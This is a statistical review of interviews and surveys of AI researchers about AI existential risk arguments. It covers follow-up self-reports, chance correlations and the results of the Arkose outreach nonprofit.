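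The correlation does not establish this, partly because about 9% of his respondents were safety researchers, who knew the vocabulary. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that risks are overstated was 1.6, compared with 3.3 among academics. In an illustrative calculation where being a safety researcher correlates at 0.5 with familiarity, this group alone could produce an overall correlation of about -0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

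Field also tested whether short readings would change participants' beliefs. He randomly assigned each participant one of four texts and then asked about their beliefs again. Three texts were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but he found no significant effect. This is evidence against persuasion by a text that takes less than five minutes to read, but weak evidence about longer exposure. The sample was also small, with only 87 people across the four groups continuing past the reading. The survey is not fully independent of Gates's work, because Field used Claude to extract common objections from 42 of Gates's interviews and turned them into his survey statements.

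Larger surveys find the same association but don't explain it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which the median estimate of extinction risk was 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it.

There is clearer evidence that worried people seek the subject out. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a talk on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers had given a mean of 16.2% to a similar question in 2023. The audience was not made up of AI researchers, and the surveys were more than two years apart, but a gap that large before the talk must partly reflect who chose to attend. Self-selection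 probably also explains some of the difference among Gates's interviewees.

### Expecting AGI

People who thought AGI would happen were more likely to accept the alignment argument (rho = 0.28) and the instrumental argument (rho = 0.27). Of the 72 people who expected AGI and responded to the alignment argument, 46 (64%) accepted it, compared with six of the 20 (30%) who said only that AGI would never happen. For the instrumental argument, the figures were 49 of 72 (68%) and six of 17 (35%).

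Of the 52 people who accepted the alignment argument, 46 (88%) expected AGI, but many people who expected AGI rejected the argument. Shermohammed writes that expecting AGI is "almost like" a prerequisite for accepting the argument, and Gates draws a similar conclusion about concern over AI risk in general.

Much of the asymmetry arises because far more people expected AGI than accepted the alignment argument. Even if the two beliefs were unrelated, 78% of those who accepted the argument would have expected AGI, while only 57% of those who expected AGI would have accepted the argument. The association raises both percentages by the same proportion, to 88% and 64%. Calling belief in AGI a "prerequisite" for accepting the argument is a little too strong, because six people accepted it while denying that AGI would ever exist. Those views are consistent, since someone can think a machine would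 be dangerous if built and also think nobody will build it.

People who expected AGI within 50 years or after more than 200 years accepted the alignment argument more often than those who expected it in 50 to 200 years. Shermohammed warns that the variation is too large to draw much from this. But interest in working on alignment declined steadily as timelines got longer.

### How many of these links could be luck

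Shermohammed tested interviewees' personal traits against 12 answers or combinations of answers. Row numbers in her published tables imply that she tested 31 traits when using the fields interviewees stated and 30 when using the fields in their profiles, or about 372 and 360 tests. If no trait were related to any answer, chance alone would produce about 18 or 19 p-values below 0.05 in each set, compared with the 17 and 26 she lists.

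Both tables include the same 18 traits other than field, such as university rank, job level and country. Separating these from the fields shows where the extra results come from. All the figures in this table are computed.

| Traits tested | Tests | Expected below 0.05 by luck | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits other than field | 216 | 10.8 | 11 |
| Stated fields | 156 | 7.8 | 6 |
| Profile fields | 144 | 7.2 | 15 |

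Only the profile fields have clearly more low p-values than chance would produce. Eight of those 15 low p-values concern who had heard of AI safety or alignment, and what people work on plausibly affects which terms they come across. Links between field and opinion about risk have much less support.

The stricter Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or below. With 360 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.00014. Only two results meet it, and they are nearly the same. Inference researchers were more likely to have heard of alignment, and more likely to have heard of both safety and alignment. All nine inference researchers had heard of alignment, compared with 31 of the other 87 people. No result in the table for stated fields meets the threshold. The university result has a p-value of 0.0018,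 about 13 times the threshold.

The tests overlap. University rank, for example, accounts for five of the 17 low p-values in the first list, but those five involve only three separate answers and two combinations of them. Overlap does not change how many low p-values to expect on average, but it makes them cluster, so a total of 26 is less remarkable than it would be for unrelated tests. It also makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. A link that fails the correction may still be real, but it would need to appear again in a new sample before anyone relied on it.

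The link between expecting AGI and accepting the arguments is more credible. Shermohammed compared nine main answers with one another, making 36 pairs. Six pairs have p-values below 0.05, while chance would produce about two. The two AGI links, at 0.006 and 0.012, don't meet the corrected threshold of 0.0014. But most people would have predicted them before seeing any data, so they need less correction for chance than a pattern found by searching hundreds of pairs.

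### Whom Gates decided to approach

Gates spent more than 40 hours going through the report's graphs to find out which researchers would be most receptive to a conversation about alignment. Gates then planned to approach more people in inference and reinforcement learning and to pay less attention to optimization and computer vision. Mathematics and theory, NLP and near-term safety also seemed worth approaching, though their results were harder to interpret. Gates also considered which fields have skills useful for alignment research. Gates says the field data are "chaotic" and should not be trusted.

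More than 80% of NLP researchers rejected at least one of the arguments, and none expected AGI within 50 years, although language models were about to drive much of the progress in AI. Yet four of the six who gave a usable answer were interested in working on alignment. Choosing fields by their agreement with the arguments would therefore have excluded a group that was unusually willing to help.

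Gates also looked at *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, a study of data from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, and its findings on career stage differ from those of the interviews. In the survey, researchers with five years of experience or less saw greater risks from advanced AI than more experienced researchers did. In the interviews, people who rejected the arguments were if anything slightly younger, and those who accepted them had higher average h-indices.

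The evidence on sector is even less clear. Gates found no real difference in the interviews but read two of the survey's graphs, on extremely bad outcomes and losing control of AI, as showing that industry was more worried than academia. The text of *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* agrees about losing control but describes academia as more concerned about existential risk. It may be referring to another question about extinction, which Gates's comparison of sectors leaves out. A year later, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found a median estimate of extinction risk of 5% in both sectors. Anyone planning similar conversations has little reason to choose people by sector.

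## What interviewees reported five to six months later

On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers three yes/no questions. The first was whether Gates could publish an anonymized transcript. The others were "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" and "Did the interview cause you to take any new actions in your work?" Gates did not email the other 11, who had agreed to publication before their interviews. The five recommended researchers were among those 11, so the follow-up covers only conference authors.

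Of the 86 people, 82 replied to the email or to a reminder. The intervals in the table are calculated.

| Question | Said yes | Share of 82 | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the transcript | 72 | 88% | 79% to 93% |
| Lasting effect on beliefs | 42 | 51% | 40% to 62% |
| New action at work | 12 | 15% | 9% to 24% |

If the four people who didn't reply had all said no, the shares reporting lasting effects and new actions would have fallen only slightly, to 49% and 14%. Shermohammed and Gates take the high response rate as a sign that the interviews went well, though the request about transcripts also gave people a practical reason to answer.

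It is harder to know how much effect the interviews had. There was no group of similar researchers whom Gates had not interviewed, so each person had to judge what they would have thought or done without the interview. That was difficult because so many new AI systems came out that spring. A researcher who became more interested in AGI after seeing them might have partly credited the interview.

The interviewees also sent their replies to Gates, who had conducted the interviews, and this may have encouraged polite answers. But politeness can't explain all the replies, since 40 people said the interview had no lasting effect and 70 reported no new action.

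A yes doesn't show the size or direction of an effect. Someone who became much more worried about AI would answer yes, and so would someone who became surer that the worry was misguided. Some people added comments, and in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates writes that the comments about beliefs suggested the question had captured something meaningful to many people. Those who explained why they had taken no new action mentioned things like projects and decision-making, so at least some seem to have been thinking of substantial changes. Gates concedes that it's hard to know what a yes to either question meant.

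### Changing one's mind during the interview

Gates had already asked some people at the end of the interview whether they had changed their minds on anything. Of the 58 who responded, 24 (41%) said yes, 12 gave an ambiguous answer and 22 said no. The 41% is probably too high for all 97 interviewees, because Gates asked selectively and only asked explicitly in later interviews. If none of the other 39 had changed their minds, the share would be 25%.

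Fifty people answered both this question and the follow-up. Of those who had changed their minds, about 78% later reported a lasting effect, compared with about 30% of the rest (both figures are calculated from the correlation). This correlation is the strongest among the main answers (rho = 0.49, p = 0.0004) and remains significant after correcting for the 36 pairs tested. The only other correlation that does is between having heard of AI safety and having heard of AI alignment, which is uninteresting because the taggers treated alignment as part of safety and almost never recorded someone as knowing only about alignment.

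Gates concludes that asking people whether they have changed their minds is a useful test of how a conversation went, and the answer does seem to predict what they will say later. But both answers are the same person's opinion of the same conversation, and the answers could match for reasons other than a change in belief. Some people say an interesting discussion changed their mind, while others say so only after a complete reversal. Someone who liked Gates might say yes both times, and someone who remembered saying yes in February might want to be consistent in July.

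A more direct measure would be to ask interviewees for the same belief, such as the chance of AGI within 50 years, before the interview, just after it and six months later. Severin Field measured beliefs before and after the reading in his experiment, but Gates did not do so in the interviews.

People who said they had changed their minds were no more likely than others to have accepted the alignment argument (rho = 0.01), and only slightly more likely to have accepted the instrumental argument (rho = 0.10). The interviews may still have persuaded some people, because anyone who agreed from the start counts as accepting an argument without having changed their mind. But a reported change of mind can't be taken as agreement with Gates. The question covered anything in the interview, including when AGI might arrive. People who thought AGI would never happen almost never reported a change of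 mind.

The results also differed by field. None of the seven NLP researchers who answered had changed their minds. Seven of the ten people who named computer vision as their field had, compared with 17 of the other 48 (all calculated). Vision researchers had been more skeptical than most, so the interview may have given them more to reconsider. But these two results came from a search through hundreds of pairs of variables, so they may be due to chance. Gates looked for traits that predict how flexible a person's beliefs are and concluded that there were none.

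### Lasting effects and agreement

People who had not accepted the alignment argument were at least as likely to report lasting effects as those who had. The table gives the follow-up answers for both arguments, with calculated head counts. "Everyone else" includes a few people who never responded to the argument.

| Response in the interview | People | Lasting effect | New action |
|---|---|---|---|
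| Accepted the alignment argument | 47 | 21 (45%) | 9 (19%) |
| Everyone else | 35 | 21 (60%) | 3 (9%) |
| Accepted the instrumental argument | 46 | 25 (54%) | 5 (11%) |
| Everyone else | 36 | 17 (47%) | 7 (19%) |

Half of the 42 people who reported a lasting effect had therefore never called the alignment argument valid, so the 51% is not the share of researchers whom Gates persuaded.

Shermohammed suggests that even unconvinced participants found the discussion intellectually interesting. People who accepted the argument may also have often believed something similar already, so the interview had less to change. Some of those who rejected it may have accepted it later, and others may have become more confident that it was wrong. The yes/no answers fit all of these explanations. The gap between 45% and 60% could also be due to chance, since two groups of this size would differ by at least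 that much about one time in six if there were no real difference.

New actions were more common among people who had accepted the alignment argument, but this comparison rests on only 12 people. New actions were less common among people who had accepted the instrumental argument. Shermohammed calls that result strange and wonders what kind of people the instrumental question picks out. If agreeing with the arguments strongly affected what people did afterwards, both comparisons should show more new actions among those who agreed. The mismatch is most likely due to the small numbers.

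Interviewees' AGI timelines also did little to predict who would report a lasting effect or a new action. Those who expected AGI to take more than 200 years were less likely to report either, but some who had said AGI would never happen did take new action. After going through all these comparisons, Gates called the data "a wash" for predicting who would be affected.

### Who took new action

Of the 13 people who had shown interest in working on alignment, 11 answered the follow-up, and none of them had done anything new at work because of the interview. But of the 28 people who had declined to work on alignment and answered the follow-up, seven had taken new action because of it. The other five people who took new action had no recorded answer about alignment work.

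Shermohammed notes that if the interested group had acted at the same 25% rate as those who had declined, about three of the 11 would have taken new action. The chance that none would have done so is about 4% at that rate (0.75¹¹) and about 18% at the overall rate of 15%.

The 4% figure makes the result look more surprising than it is, because the 25% rate comes from only 28 people. A fairer figure is about 8%, the chance that all seven people who acted would be among the 28 and none among the 11 if they were assigned at random. Nobody predicted this pattern, and Shermohammed found it among many other comparisons, so there is no good reason to think that expressing interest makes people less likely to act.

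The result is still a reason to be cautious about counting expressions of interest as success. Nearly all of the interested researchers had set conditions, which may not have been met. The group that declined also included people already working on near-term safety, for whom a new action could have been a small change to an existing project. Gates suggests that a new action might also mean getting a colleague involved, which doesn't require changing one's own research.

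Of the 12 people who took new action, ten had never heard of AI alignment before the interview, one had, and one person's answer is missing. That is ten of the 50 people new to the term and one of the 31 who knew it (calculated). This makes sense, because people who already knew the arguments had had time to act on them or decide against it. None of the researchers already working on alignment reported a lasting effect or a new action. The difference between people who had and hadn't heard of alignment has a p-value of 0.03, which is weak evidence after so many tests.

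An even stronger correlation involves researchers in computational neuroscience or biology. Four of the seven took new action, compared with eight of the other 75 (calculated). The p-value is 0.0007, one of the lowest for any link between a trait and an answer, but there is no obvious reason for the link. Patterns like this can easily arise when only a dozen people took new action, and most of this one would disappear if two of those four had answered differently.

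### Advice for later conversations

Shermohammed and Gates used the interviews to advise people who want more researchers to work on AI safety. They mainly recommend offering researchers concrete technical problems close to their existing work. Interested researchers wanted to know what alignment research included, where it overlapped with their own field and which problems they could tackle with their skills.

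Gates thinks many people understood the question about working on alignment to mean whether they were free to take on a related project. For example, a computer vision researcher might be able to add a study of how image models fail in unfamiliar conditions, but not to abandon a research program and start again.

This advice is fairly well supported, because it follows from what the researchers said they needed. It also fits the lack of action among the interested group. Gates had given them reasons for concern, but many still lacked a specific project.

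The two also attribute some of the interviews' success to the long one-on-one format. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates argues that established researchers have more settled worldviews than students, so changing their minds takes dialogue and individual attention. That is plausible, but Gates did not compare the format with a shorter or group one.

Their other suggestions concern particular kinds of listener:

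- People who think AGI will never happen often have a very different view of the world, and a fellow AI researcher with a strong technical background may be the best person to discuss it with them.
- Many researchers assume that companies, governments or society are already dealing with the risks. They may be interested to hear how small and poorly funded the safety community is compared with the groups building AI.
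- Familiarity varies widely, so anyone doing this work should prepare several introductions with different amounts of background.
- It helps to separate the risks of advanced AI from misuse by people and from the problems of current systems.

### Arkose

Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that put much of this advice into practice. Its staff held one-on-one calls with experienced machine-learning professionals, such as professors and research engineers, to help them get involved in AI safety research. A call covered the reasons for concern, research related to the person's expertise, and specific jobs or sources of funding. Staff could then introduce the person to one of about 40 expert advisors. Arkose told a potential supporter that it often stressed the field's legitimacy by pointing out that researchers could publish such work at top conferences and get funding for it.

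Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke with 311 professionals. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96% of participants had only one. Of those who gave feedback right after their first call, 78% said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety.

Only 52% of participants gave that feedback, so the 78% represents about 41% of everyone who had a call. The true share could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the others benefited, to 89%, if all of them did. It is probably below 78%, since people who found a call useless have less reason to fill in a form about it.

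The reported effects were mostly modest. Earlier, when Arkose had 115 feedback forms, the most common answer, chosen by 42 people, was that the call had sped up their involvement by one to three months. Three reported a "significant trajectory change". Arkose put the cost at about $1,000 per call. If the participants judged correctly, Arkose spent roughly $1,100 to $2,500 for each person whose involvement sped up, depending on how many of those who gave no feedback had benefited.

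The results do not seem to depend on Gates personally. Victoria Brook took over as director and ran the later calls. Of the 38 people who gave feedback on her calls, 76% said the call had accelerated their involvement, compared with 79% for Gates. The 2022 interviews don't allow this comparison because Gates held all of them.

Arkose also sent a form six months after each call. Of the first 12 people to return it, five had applied for new jobs because of the call and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. These answers are more informative than a yes to "new actions", because a job application is a definite event with a clear direction. But 12 replies are few compared with the 223 calls made by then, even though some of those calls were less than six months old. People with something to report were probably the most likely to reply. When a reader asked whether it tracked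 career changes and publications, Arkose shared a chart of six-month answers but withheld individual cases for privacy reasons.

Arkose then closed because it could not raise enough money. It had sought $200,000 to continue for another year, and several funders had said that it was close to meeting their standard. Arkose wrote in its closing statement that it had applied to all the major funders of such work and received little or no feedback. It guessed that funders might worry that poor outreach would put senior researchers off the subject. Because the funders' reasons are not known, the closure is not good evidence that the calls failed.

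The two sets of self-reports have different strengths.

| | 2022 interviews | Arkose calls |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Paid research interview, with no mention of AI safety | Call with an AI safety organization |
| Main feedback | After five to six months | Right after the first call |
| Response rate | 95% | 52% |
| Effect reported | 51% lasting effect, 15% new action | 78% faster involvement in AI safety |

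The gap between Arkose's 78% and the 15% of Gates's interviews that led to new action does not show that Arkose's calls worked five times as well. Arkose selected conference authors who seemed likely to benefit, and its other participants were referred or applied themselves. They had also just discussed their next steps, so they could say the call had sped them up before they had done anything. The interview follow-up is better evidence of effects that lasted several months, because nearly everyone replied, but Arkose's survey shows more clearly whether people moved toward AI safety, because Arkose asked specifically about involvement in it.

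A waiting list could have given either project the comparison group it lacked. Staff could have randomly assigned half of the people who signed up to have their call at once and the other half to wait six months. Before the second group's calls, staff could have asked both groups what new actions they had taken. If 15% of the first group and 5% of the second had taken some new action, a trial would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Arkose's 311 participants would have been enough if nearly all of them replied.
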